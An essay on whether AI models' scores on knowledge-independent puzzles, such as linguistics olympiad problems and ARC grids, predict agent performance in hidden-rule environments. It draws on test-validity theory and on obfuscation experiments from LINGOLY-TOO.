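# Do Scores on Knowledge-Independent Puzzles Predict Reasoning in New Scientific and Interactive Environments?

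## Puzzles without prior knowledge and worlds with unknown rules

A knowledge-independent puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so facts learned beforehand should not help. An AI model might have to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences, or find the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. Researchers test models on large numbers of these puzzles, and many people take a high score as a sign that a model can reason in general. If so, the score should also predict how well an AI agent (a model that acts repeatedly and sees the result of each action) would do in a game, laboratory or workplace whose rules it has to discover. A small example shows how far apart the two situations are.

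### A language in five sentences

Take an invented language, with these sentences and their translations:

1. *Dopa kuvo sime.* The child sees the dog.
2. *Dopa sime kuvoti.* The dogs see the child.
3. *Gelu kuvo rafuti.* The birds follow the dog.
4. *Gelu rafuti sime.* The child follows the birds.
5. *Dopa rafu kuvo.* The dog sees the bird.

The task is to translate "The children see the birds."

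A solver can first work out the vocabulary, ignoring the ending *-ti* on some words. *Dopa* occurs in sentences 1, 2 and 5, which are exactly the sentences about seeing. *Gelu* occurs in 3 and 4, the sentences about following. In the same way, *sime* matches "child" (1, 2, 4), *kuvo* matches "dog" (1, 2, 3, 5) and *rafu* matches "bird" (3, 4, 5). No two words occur in the same set of sentences, so each has one possible meaning.

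The ending *-ti* means "more than one". *Kuvo* has it where the translation has "dogs", *rafu* has it where the translation has "birds", and singular nouns never have it. The word order is the action, then whoever undergoes it, then whoever does it. Sentence 1 is literally "see dog child" and means that the child sees the dog. Sentence 2 is literally "see child dogs" and means that the dogs see the child. Sentences 3 to 5 follow the same order. The answer is *Dopa rafuti simeti*. The form *simeti* appears nowhere in the examples, so the solver has to apply the plural rule to produce it.

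*Rosetta Stone Linguistic Problems* (Bozhanov and Derzhanski, 2013) describes how writers construct competition puzzles. A puzzle must be self-sufficient and allow only one plausible explanation of the data, and even a simple rule needs at least two examples. Writers also look for "parasitic solutions", which fit all the data but are wrong about the language. For example, an early version of an Inuktitut puzzle let solvers believe that a construction depended on whether the verb began with a vowel, when it really depended on the meaning of the object. The writer ruled out this explanation by adding a sentence with the same construction and a verb that began with a consonant.

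In the invented language, the author included sentence 4 to prevent a mistake. Without it, *-ti* appears only on creatures that are doing something, so a solver could reasonably decide that the ending marks several *doers* and wrongly answer *Dopa rafu simeti*. Real puzzles can also depend on a single sentence. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, examined 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad and found that in 46 of them, at least one example contained a word that was needed for a question and appeared in no other example.

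The puzzle does presuppose some knowledge. The solver must read English, know that dogs and birds are countable, and distinguish whoever performs an action from whatever it affects. Bozhanov and Derzhanski set the limit at what secondary schools commonly teach. "Knowledge-independent" therefore means independent of anything beyond a baseline that all solvers share. The term describes the puzzle author's intent, and a model may still use knowledge that the author did not expect. Majmudar and Filatova deleted one needed example and told three models to abstain if the remaining evidence was insufficient. The models seldom abstained and often answered correctly anyway. Recall of published puzzles or inference from related word forms could explain this, but the experiment does not distinguish between them.

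### The same language with no examples

In a variant of this puzzle, a speaker of the language replaces the five sentences. The solver can ask the speaker to translate five English sentences of the solver's choice, and must then translate "The children see the birds."

"The child sees the dog" brings the reply *Dopa kuvo sime*. A natural second question swaps the roles, and "The dog sees the child" brings *Dopa sime kuvo*. Two readings fit both replies. Either *kuvo* means the dog and the doer comes last, or *kuvo* means the child and the doer comes second. A third question, "The child sees the bird", brings *Dopa rafu sime*. Because *sime* stays and *rafu* replaces *kuvo*, *kuvo* must mean the dog and the doer must come last.

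The reply to the fourth question, "The dogs see the child", is *Dopa sime kuvoti*. The ending *-ti* could mark any plural, or only a plural subject. If the solver uses the one remaining question to ask for "The birds see the child", the reply will contain *rafuti*, which fits both ideas, and the solver will have to guess the final translation. Asking for "The child sees the dogs" instead shows that *-ti* marks any plural, because in the reply, *Dopa kuvoti sime*, the word for the dogs has the ending even though they are being seen.

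*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (Cordella and Cappelli, 2026) scores a question by counting how many of the *n* surviving hypotheses predict that the relevant word will appear in the reply. If that count is *V*, the question's value is min(*V*, *n* − *V*). The best question has the highest value because it splits the hypotheses most evenly. In the ending, where *n* = 2, the question about the birds has *V* = 2 and a value of 0, while the question about the child and the dogs has *V* = 1 and a value of 1.

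The experiment was a larger version of the same exercise. A scripted learner had to work out six words of an invented language by asking for descriptions of scenes from a stock of 32. When the test scenes were random, 12 of 50 runs ended with at least one false translation that the learner had accepted as established. When the learner chose scenes by the splitting rule and had a second attempt at unresolved words, none of 50 did. A second attempt with random scenes did not help. The learner eliminated hypotheses in the same way throughout, so the difference came from the evidence. The world was tiny and the speaker perfectly reliable, but the result shows that a learner can make good inferences without choosing its evidence well.

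Language models have the same difficulty. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), models guessed a hidden category, such as "animals", after seeing three members of a narrower one, such as vertebrates. They could propose further triples and learn whether they fitted the hidden category. As with the solver who thinks *-ti* marks several doers, a guess that is too narrow passes every test that uses only examples it covers. The best of twelve models found the category in 75% of games, and models that mostly proposed triples intended to fit their current guess did worse (a rank correlation of −0.78 across the twelve). These games draw on knowledge of animals, foods and tools, so they are not knowledge-independent. The correlation may also simply reflect stronger models being better at everything, but the same pattern appeared from game to game in an analysis that allowed for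 differences between models.

In the speaker version, the solver still has a stated aim and can freely choose which questions to ask. Suppose instead that the speaker describes only what toy figures are doing on a table, and that moving a figure takes the solver one action. A locked box in the corner, which nobody has mentioned, opens when the solver correctly describes the scene in the language.

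The original puzzle is a static test, in which the solver receives all the evidence at once and returns an answer. The table with the box is a hidden-rule environment, a game or simulation whose rules, and sometimes whose goal, the solver must find by acting and watching the results. The environment places at least five additional demands on the solver.

| Demand | Five-sentence puzzle | Speaker, table and box |
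|---|---|---|
| Choosing evidence | The author has picked the sentences | The solver picks each scene and pays for it |
| Finding the goal | The instructions name the sentence to translate | The solver has to suspect that the box matters |
| Remembering | Every example stays on the page | A reply is gone once spoken, unless the solver keeps notes |
| Revising beliefs | A wrong guess clashes with a sentence already in view | A wrong guess can survive until the solver sets up a scene that refutes it |
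| Planning actions | The solver only writes an answer | The solver must move the right figures in the right order before the budget runs out |

Environments combine these demands in different ways. In *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent knows that it must draw a path to a goal on a grid but has to find out which paths are valid. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) also conceal the winning condition. One DiG-bench game shows how the demands accumulate. The player has learned to build a bridge and meets a barrier three times as wide as the bridge can span. By experimenting in a sandbox, the player discovers that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length. By then it is too late to win the level, so the player has to let the remaining steps run out, start again, carry the symbol to the barrier and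 build the bridge there.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, similarly distinguish passive reasoning, where the problem contains sufficient information, from active reasoning, where the model has to ask for what is missing. There is some evidence that this difference affects scores. In *When Seeing Is not Enough* (2025), models did worse when they had to seek out the missing information than when they were given it, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

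A language model takes in text or images and produces output, so it needs a harness to play a game. The harness is software, separate from the game's rules, that feeds the model observations, keeps its notes, gives it tools and carries out its actions. Ning and colleagues' harness shows the board as text, keeps the model's list of suspected rules from one level to the next, and executes up to 16 moves per reply, with a limit of 300 actions per level.

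Such choices can affect scores more than differences between models do. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) cites a score of 38.3 out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in a simple harness, and 100 for the same model in harnesses that people had helped to develop. This advantage may not carry over to other games. Battleday and colleagues tried a harness that had reached 95.5% on the public games, and on their own hardest games it did no better than a basic one with the same model. A score in a hidden-rule environment therefore reflects both the model and the harness, whereas a puzzle score often comes from a single prompt and reply.

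### Where the puzzles come from

The Soviet linguist Andrey Zaliznyak published a collection of language puzzles of this kind in 1963, and argued that material from unfamiliar languages separates the linguistic task from knowledge of the language. A school olympiad began in Moscow two years later. The International Linguistics Olympiad began in 2003 and drew 255 contestants in 2026. Its organisers state on the *Welcome to the IOL* page that "no prior knowledge of linguistics or languages is required". *LINGOLY* (Bean, Hellsten and colleagues, 2024) uses olympiad puzzles in more than 90 languages to test AI models, and the later *LINGOLY-TOO* alters the puzzles' spelling.

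Other puzzles state the rule and test whether the solver can apply it. *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) includes new rules for arithmetic symbols, ciphers, logic and games. Grid puzzles use coloured squares instead of language, and the best known are the first two versions of ARC-AGI.

These puzzles appeal to people who test AI for much the same reason they appealed to Zaliznyak. Models are trained on a large part of the internet, which may well include published exams. Stefanova and Georgiev (2026), in *Evaluating Systematic Linguistic Reasoning in Large Language Models via Linguistics Olympiad Problems*, criticise common benchmarks for mixing reasoning with memorisation, and propose olympiad puzzles as "closed-world" tasks, solvable from the problem statement alone. The idea is that a model must reason to solve these puzzles because it cannot recall the answers.

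### Three meanings of "predict"

Even if that is right, it is still unclear what it would take for a puzzle score to predict success in an environment with hidden rules, because people use "predict" to mean at least three different things.

**Ranking** means predicting which of two models will do better, whatever their exact scores. *SHELF* (2026), a comparison of text-sorting models on synthetic and real library material, states that "Benchmark scores need not transfer for model order to remain useful." In an early round, the order of models on the synthetic material had rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.78 with their order on two real collections, where 1 would be an identical order. Ranking is easier when models' scores are further apart. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a method for filling gaps in tables of test results put 92.1% of pairs in the right order when their true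 scores differed by at least five points, and 88.0% when the minimum was two points. Those figures concern existing tests and don't show how well puzzles would rank agents in a new game.

Predicting **level** means forecasting how much success a model will have. Suppose two models solve 80% and 60% of a set of puzzles, then complete 12% and 5% of a new game. The ranking is the same, but a forecast that the better model would complete most of the game would be badly wrong. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains that a score by itself supports an estimate of performance on further items from the same source, provided that the test items are independent of the model, come from the same distribution and are numerous enough. A new game comes from a different source than the puzzles, so predicting game performance from puzzle scores takes extra assumptions. Some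 of these fall under construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of an ability.

**Timing** means forecasting when success will come. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common capability scale, estimates that the leading ones gain 0.55 units a year, and extrapolates that trend to a gain of about 1.65 units over the three years to October 2028. The paper notes that the trend could slow if its causes weaken, or speed up if AI systems accelerate AI research. Forecasting when models will succeed in a particular environment also requires knowing the score at which success begins, which is a question about level.

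A score can predict well in one of these senses and poorly in another. For example, if puzzle and game scores both rise every year, a forecast of when models will reach a given game score may be roughly right even if puzzle scores are useless for choosing between two models released in the same month.

The question is whether AI models' scores on static knowledge-independent puzzles can predict which of two models will do better in a hidden-rule environment that neither has seen, how much of that environment the better model will master, and when models will master the environments they fail in today.

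## The argument from a puzzle score to a claim about agents

The most direct way to find out whether puzzle scores predict success in hidden-rule environments is to measure both for many models and compare them. Psychologists call the outcome a test is meant to predict the test's criterion, and comparing scores with a criterion requires no theory of why the two are related. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a block test that may predict something an employer cares about, even though the employer doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks.

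The employer can check the test against workers already on the job, but nobody can check a puzzle score against performance in an environment that no model has entered yet. Cronbach and Meehl describe a counsellor with the same problem, who must forecast behaviour in situations where the test's correlation with behaviour is unknown. The counsellor has to rely on a construct, an attribute such as anxiety that is assumed to affect both the test answers and behaviour elsewhere. For puzzles, the construct is reasoning, so the forecast depends on whether the score measures reasoning and whether the new environment requires it.

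### What a score measures

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed a psychology exam. Researchers can use the scores to predict sweating without knowing what the test measures. But if they claim that it measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations. The test might instead measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' finances should give a different result. Researchers therefore look for evidence that fits only one explanation. If the scores also correlate with other people's ratings of the students' tenseness, and have almost no relation to career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

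How much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the intended ability is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put rough bounds on it. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 16%, so at least that much of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower bound for creativity's share is 36%, which puts the share between 36% and 84%. Such bounds are harder to calculate for AI models. A model with more training may both know more and reason better, so a correlation between puzzle scores and knowledge doesn't prove that models use that knowledge to solve the puzzles.

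*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main ways a test can go wrong. It can cover too little of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or something other than the construct can affect the scores (construct-irrelevant variance). As examples of the second, heavy reading requirements make a test of subject knowledge too hard for poor readers, and a comprehension test is too easy for anyone who already knows the passage. An olympiad language puzzle can have both faults. It doesn't require the solver to choose evidence, and a model that has read about a related language has an advantage. Changing the puzzle's spelling may remove that advantage, but the solver still doesn't have to choose evidence.

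A researcher can't tell from these ideas which study to do first. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that the literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence but not which kind a particular test needed. He proposed writing out the chain of inferences from the score to the conclusion and testing the most doubtful ones.

Kane's example is an algebra test that sends new college students either to calculus or to a remedial course. The stated assumptions are that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra reliably, and that the pass mark is in the right place. But the scheme also depends on the remedial course, and if that course teaches nothing, the scheme fails even if the test measures algebra perfectly. Kane also distinguishes generalisation from extrapolation. Generalisation goes from the observed answers to similar observations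 on another day or with another scorer, while extrapolation goes to a different kind of behaviour, such as using algebra outside the test. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's later framework, lists four inferences: scoring the performance, generalising to the test setting, extrapolating to the real world, and deciding what to do about the result.

### Four premises

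The corresponding chain for puzzles starts with a model's score and ends with the claim that the model will do well in hidden-rule environments. It has four premises:

1. The score reflects reasoning and not knowledge.
2. The score generalises to puzzles that the model has not seen.
3. New environments require the same reasoning.
4. That reasoning is what limits success there, or the other skills that an agent needs improve along with it.

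Premise 1 fails if models recall solutions or recognise familiar material. Researchers can test it by rewriting a puzzle's surface while keeping the steps of its solution, which is called obfuscation, and checking whether scores fall. They can also delete an example that the solution needs, as Majmudar and Filatova did, and see whether models still answer correctly. The reasons for wrong answers matter too. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores don't show that they are weak at mathematics. Likewise, a model may find the rule of a grid puzzle but lose the point because it prints the grid in the wrong format.

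Premise 2 is Kane's generalisation. If a model solves 80% of one set of olympiad puzzles, it should solve about 80% of another set from the same source. The natural test is to write new puzzles and keep them out of training. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the model's developer must not have seen them either. A developer who has studied the puzzles can build the solutions into the model, which can then solve the puzzles without having trained on them. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalization" for the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

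The argument moves from generalisation to extrapolation at premise 3. An agent in a game may have to eliminate hypotheses as a puzzle solver does, but with evidence from its own actions. It may also win without working out any rule, by systematic trial and error or because the game resembles one it knows. Messick recommends breaking a task into the processes it requires. For agents, this could mean asking them to state the rule as they play and checking whether they start to succeed when they state it correctly. Researchers can also build static and interactive versions of a problem with the same hidden rule and compare the mistakes made in each.

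Premise 4 is easy to miss because it is about everything the puzzle leaves out. It resembles Kane's hidden assumption about the remedial course. A rule-access experiment tests one half of the premise by having the same model play the same game with and without written rules. If the rules make little difference, discovering them was not the main obstacle. Training a model on puzzles alone tests the other half. Cronbach and Meehl report a similar criterion for coaching, under which a test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises both test scores and schoolwork, and a poor one if coaching raises only the test scores.

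Some evidence from scientific agents supports premise 4. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Ríos-García and colleagues that the underlying model's measured reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in task success, while the scaffold (another word for the harness) accounted for 1.5%. These shares depend on how much the models and scaffolds in the comparison differed. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended heavily on the harness. The reasoning measure was also not a puzzle score. Bisht and colleagues doubt that scores on single questions are good evidence of an ability to make discoveries. In their example, a system that accurately predicts how well battery materials conduct ions may still be unable to propose a material, have it made and interpret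 the measurements.

### A model with three stages

A small calculation shows how much depends on premise 4. Suppose that an agent has to find the relevant evidence, infer the rule from it and then act on the rule. If the stages are independent, the probability of success is

P(success) = P(evidence) × P(inference) × P(action).

An agent that explores badly but is otherwise good might have a probability of 0.3 of finding the evidence and 0.9 for each of the other two steps, so it would succeed with probability 0.243. Raising inference from 0.9 to 0.99 would remove nine-tenths of its reasoning errors but raise success only to 0.267, and perfect inference would raise it only to 0.27. Doubling the probability of finding the evidence to 0.6, with inference still at 0.9, would raise success to 0.486.

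A static puzzle supplies the evidence and requires no action beyond writing the answer, so in this model its score measures inference alone. An agent could therefore score extremely well on puzzles and still fail in most environments.

In this model, giving the agent a written rule would raise its success from 0.243 to 0.9, because it would no longer need to explore or infer. Most of that gain comes from skipping exploration, since good evidence alone would raise success to 0.81. A large gain from rule access therefore doesn't show that an agent is bad at inferring rules. An experiment can separate poor exploration from poor inference by giving the agent good evidence and leaving it to infer the rule.

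Independence here means that the agent is just as likely to infer the rule, if it has the evidence, in environments where it explores well as in those where it explores badly. The same goes for acting on the rule. In practice, some environments are probably easier than others at every stage. In the extreme case, the agent infers and uses the rule in every environment where it finds the evidence, so it succeeds with probability 0.3 and better inference adds nothing. At the opposite extreme, the agent fails at inference or action only in environments where it finds the evidence, and never fails at both in the same one. It then succeeds with probability 0.1, and raising the probability of inference to 0.99 almost doubles that, to 0.19.

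Real agents can also go back and explore again. With three independent attempts at finding the evidence, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, and the overall success rate rises to 0.53. The number of actions an environment allows can therefore matter as much as a large difference in ability.

Those correlations are between stages within one model. Premise 4 also concerns correlations between models, as these three invented ones illustrate:

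| Model | Finding evidence | Inferring the rule | Acting on it | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.243 |
| B, better at exploring and inferring | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.513 |
| C, better at inferring only | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.267 |

If puzzle scores equal the inference column, they rank A and B correctly. The five-point difference between the two models' scores accompanies a doubling of success, but almost all of that gain comes from exploration. Model C has the best puzzle score but does about half as well as B. Puzzle scores will therefore rank models well if the three abilities usually improve together, but badly if some developers improve puzzle-solving alone. Even when the ranking is right, the level of success can't be inferred from the puzzle score, because it also depends on the other two columns.

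A puzzle score can predict well for the same reason even if premise 3 is false. For example, agents might win a game by methodical search, without inferring a rule. If larger and better-trained models are better at both search and puzzles, puzzle scores will still rank them roughly correctly, as the block test does for the employer's workers.

Premise 1 can also fail without weakening the prediction. Messick notes that if the outcome being predicted also requires reading skill, the reading demands of a knowledge test are relevant to the prediction, although they still distort the score as a measure of knowledge. Similarly, a puzzle score that partly reflects knowledge might predict success in a simulated chemistry laboratory better than a pure measure of reasoning would. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that support for what a score means is separate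 from support for how people use it, and that the word "validity" has led people to confuse the two.

This kind of prediction is useful and holds for models and environments like those that showed the correlation, but it may fail when developers start to train on puzzles or when a new environment rewards something else. Without evidence for premises 3 and 4, we have little basis for saying in advance which changes will make it fail.

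### What benchmark makers report

Makers of AI tests often leave out much of this argument. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. (Bean also led the work on LINGOLY.) A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then chose the final 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

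| Practice | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Reasoning was the most common subject, covered in 18.5% of the articles. Of the definitions the articles gave, 47.8% were of contested concepts. Only the comparison with a more realistic setting provides direct evidence about extrapolation, and more than two-thirds of the articles did not include one. The 53.4% figure is also generous, since it includes articles that merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

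The review itself has limits. Most articles had one main reviewer, and in a sample of 46 reviewed twice, the average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should:

- define the phenomenon;
- measure nothing else;
- choose representative items;
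- acknowledge the limits of reused data;
- prepare for test material leaking into training;
- compare models statistically;
- analyse errors;
- justify the benchmark's validity.

The review's example of an unrepresentative sample is AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Scores on it would not predict how models handle larger numbers. The review also finds that GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but less so when people interpret its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning". Premises 3 and 4 have to support that kind of extension.

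Other researchers have begun to check validity with data from many benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent validity (tests of similar abilities should agree) and discriminant validity (tests of different abilities should not agree too closely). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compares statistical models of the abilities behind benchmark scores.

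### Can one kind of puzzle measure general ability?

The best-known case for using puzzles to measure general ability is Chollet's. He argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. People are not born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program may have no such ability. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

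skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the measure is an average of these contributions over a range of tasks, weighted by their value. Priors are what the system knows at the start, experience is what it learns from during training, and generalisation difficulty is high when the task differs greatly from anything the system or its developer has met. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, and one needed a tenth as much prior knowledge and experience, its contribution is ten times as large.

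Nobody can measure everything that a model trained on much of the internet already knows. Chollet accepts that measuring prior knowledge in full is impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He designed the grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the first version of ARC-AGI, to limit the problem. Each puzzle has its own rule and an average of 3.3 worked examples. The puzzles presuppose only a published list of basic concepts, chosen to be close to what humans are born with. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private.

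The format is nevertheless static, so the puzzles cover only part of what "acquiring a skill" ordinarily involves. Chollet also treated prediction as something to test rather than a consequence of a good definition. His list of requirements for an ideal benchmark begins with validity, which in practice means measuring how success on the benchmark relates to success on a range of real-world tasks.

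Two replies question the definition's scope. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstraction puzzles may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

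Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to claims of generality based on any benchmark. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. After seeing rooms for carrots and for tall things, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that a finite set of test items likewise cannot represent "language understanding" or "visual understanding", and that adding more items won't change this.

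Raji and colleagues also show how haphazardly benchmark tasks can be chosen. GLUE, a set of language tasks that became a standard measure of progress, began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, some of which its creators dropped for reasons such as licensing problems and complicated formats. If the tasks measured a general ability, Raji and colleagues argue, one would expect them to have been chosen systematically, based on a theory of that ability. They don't deny that benchmarks are useful, but they want each one to test a concrete, well-defined task. They suggest studying broader abilities by other means, such as purpose-built test suites, error analysis, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

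Chollet's work contains a partial answer. He had already criticised GLUE because developers know its tasks in advance and can prepare for them. Unseen puzzles with a stated list of assumptions avoid that problem and come closer to the theory-based design that Raji and colleagues ask for. But a test of 200 unseen grid puzzles is still narrow, because every task is a grid puzzle.

The employer's block test gives a better answer. It is useful without being a small-scale copy of the job, so a narrow test can predict a great deal. Raji and colleagues' objection counts against inferring from a single puzzle score that a model can reason in general. It is much weaker against the claim that puzzle scores rank models correctly on a named set of hidden-rule games, with a given harness and a fixed number of actions, because anyone with access to the models and the games can check that claim.

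## Altered puzzles: does the score exclude knowledge?

The first premise of the argument from puzzle scores is that the scores reflect reasoning and not knowledge. One way to check this is to remove the evidence a puzzle provides. A United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad problem on Beja, a language of north-east Sudan, gave solvers 19 translated sentences. Without those sentences, a solver could translate "A man meets the mouse" into Beja only by knowing the language or by guessing.

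In LINGOLY, the 2024 benchmark of olympiad puzzles, Bean and colleagues make this check by measuring how far a model's score drops when they remove the examples. In a June 2025 rerun, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 41.7% of answers exactly right with the examples and 13.6% without them. Some of the 13.6% was probably guesswork, since some questions have only a few possible answers.

The check misses some uses of knowledge. A model trained on a little Welsh might score near zero when translating sentences without the examples, but use the examples to confirm words it had partly learned. Its score with the examples would then still depend on knowledge.

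### Respelling a language

In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to block both uses of knowledge by obfuscating 82 British olympiad problems. They removed the names of languages and places, and swapped letters to produce up to six respelled versions of each problem. With the originals, this gave 6,995 sub-questions. A model that knows Turkish will recognise *sonsuz* ("endless") but is unlikely to recognise *pölpüb*, the same word in one of the respelled versions.

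Swapping letters at random can ruin a puzzle, as the Turkish problem shows. The ending of *sonsuz* means "without", and its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word before it:

| Last vowel of the word | Lips | Tongue | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*, *i* | spread | front | *-siz* |
| *a*, *ı* | spread | back | *-sız* |
| *ö*, *ü* | rounded | front | *-süz* |
| *o*, *u* | rounded | back | *-suz* |

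The two vowels in each row share a lip shape and a tongue position. The puzzle includes notes on pronunciation, so a solver can discover this pattern.

Suppose a permutation swaps only *i* and *u*. The ending is now *-suz* after *e* and *-siz* after *o*, and the pattern no longer follows from pronunciation. A solver who has no example of the ending after *e* would reasonably choose *-siz* and get it wrong. A valid permutation moves whole rows. In *pölpüb*, *o* has become *ö* and *u* has become *ü*, so the two vowels still share a row. Moving whole rows allows 4! = 24 arrangements, counting the original, out of the 8! = 40,320 possible for eight vowels.

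Khouja and colleagues wrote separate swapping rules for every problem and deliberately left some words unchanged. In a problem on Taa, many contestants had started by guessing that *bòkòsè* meant "box", so respelling that word would have made the problem harder. A little knowledge of English therefore still helps with the altered puzzles. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps led to the answers.

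An answer scores 1 if it matches the official answer exactly and 0 otherwise. The benchmark averages these scores over the sub-questions and respelled versions of each question, then over the questions in each problem, and finally over the 82 problems, so a long problem counts no more than a short one. Near misses earn nothing, because partial credit can reward copying. In one Ulwa question, for example, the correct translation of "your iguana" (with a plural "your") was *kahmanama*, and Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*. Most of the letters are right, but the examples already contained *kahma*, "iguana", and the model got the possessive wrong.

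The best score was about 0.59 on the original problems and 0.48 on the respelled ones. The 0.48 was from GPT-5, released in August 2025, whose score ranged from 0.81 on the easiest of five difficulty levels to less than 0.31 on the hardest.

### What the fall measures

Several results suggest that lost knowledge accounts for part of the fall. When Khouja and colleagues removed the examples and tested GPT-4o again, it scored 0.07 in the original spelling and 0.01 in the altered spelling on answers that were hard to guess. In one case it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh with no examples.

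The fall also tended to be larger for languages with more speakers, which usually have more text for models to train on. This relation was statistically significant at the two hardest levels. Scores dropped by 0.59 on the Japanese and Finnish problems and by 0.57 on the Italian one, although Finnish has only about five million speakers. The number of speakers is only a rough guide to the amount of text.

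A model might solve a puzzle because it knows the language or because it remembers the published answers. To separate these possibilities, Khouja and colleagues obtained five problems from the 2025 British olympiad before the organisers put them online. Scores still fell after respelling, from 0.25 to 0.15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.10 to 0.08 for o3-mini. The models could not have memorised those answers, so memorisation cannot fully explain the drop.

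But respelling also produces strange strings of letters, which could lower scores by themselves. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, which correspond to letter sequences that are common in ordinary text. A respelled word breaks into unusual chunks. Khouja and colleagues tested this explanation with Aya 23, a multilingual model, by forcing it to read the puzzle language letter by letter:

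| How Aya 23 read the words | Original spelling | Respelled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tokens | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| Dashes between letters | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| One token per letter | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

Separating the letters did not help with the respelled puzzles, so Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokenisation alone does not explain the fall. The result is less clear because separating the letters also removed half or more of the advantage of the original spelling, as the last column shows. Perhaps a model recognises a language by its familiar chunks, in which case breaking them up also removes some of its access to what it knows about the language. Aya 23 also got fewer than one answer in ten right, and a stronger model might behave differently.

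If respelling also lowers people's scores, the drop must have a cause other than lost knowledge of the language, because people don't read in tokens and few know any Warlpiri or Kabyle. Khouja and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 172 adults who spoke only English and had university degrees. Each person had up to 45 minutes for one of six easy problems. Half the group saw the original spelling and half saw a respelled version. The average score was 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the respelling, a fall of 5.7 percentage points.

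The evidence for that fall is modest. One statistical test gave a p-value of 0.041 and another gave 0.059, on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05. The participants found the problems very hard, and only half of the participants did better than chance. On two of the six problems, participants given the respelled version scored higher.

It is also uncertain why people did worse. The respelled words may have looked so unfamiliar that participants gave up sooner, and weak evidence suggests they spent less time on the respelled problems. Respelling may also have kept some participants from using what they knew. The problem on Umbrian, an ancient language of Italy, included the Latin words *populum* and *urbs*, which an English speaker can connect with "population" and "urban" only in their original spelling.

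Khouja and colleagues give two figures for the models' average fall on the same six problems, 8.6 points in the main text and 12.8 in an appendix. For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, they report a fall of 5.8 points, about the same as for people. Unfamiliarity might therefore account for the better models' whole fall on easy problems, so we can't assume that knowledge explains all of the 11-point fall in the best score on the full benchmark.

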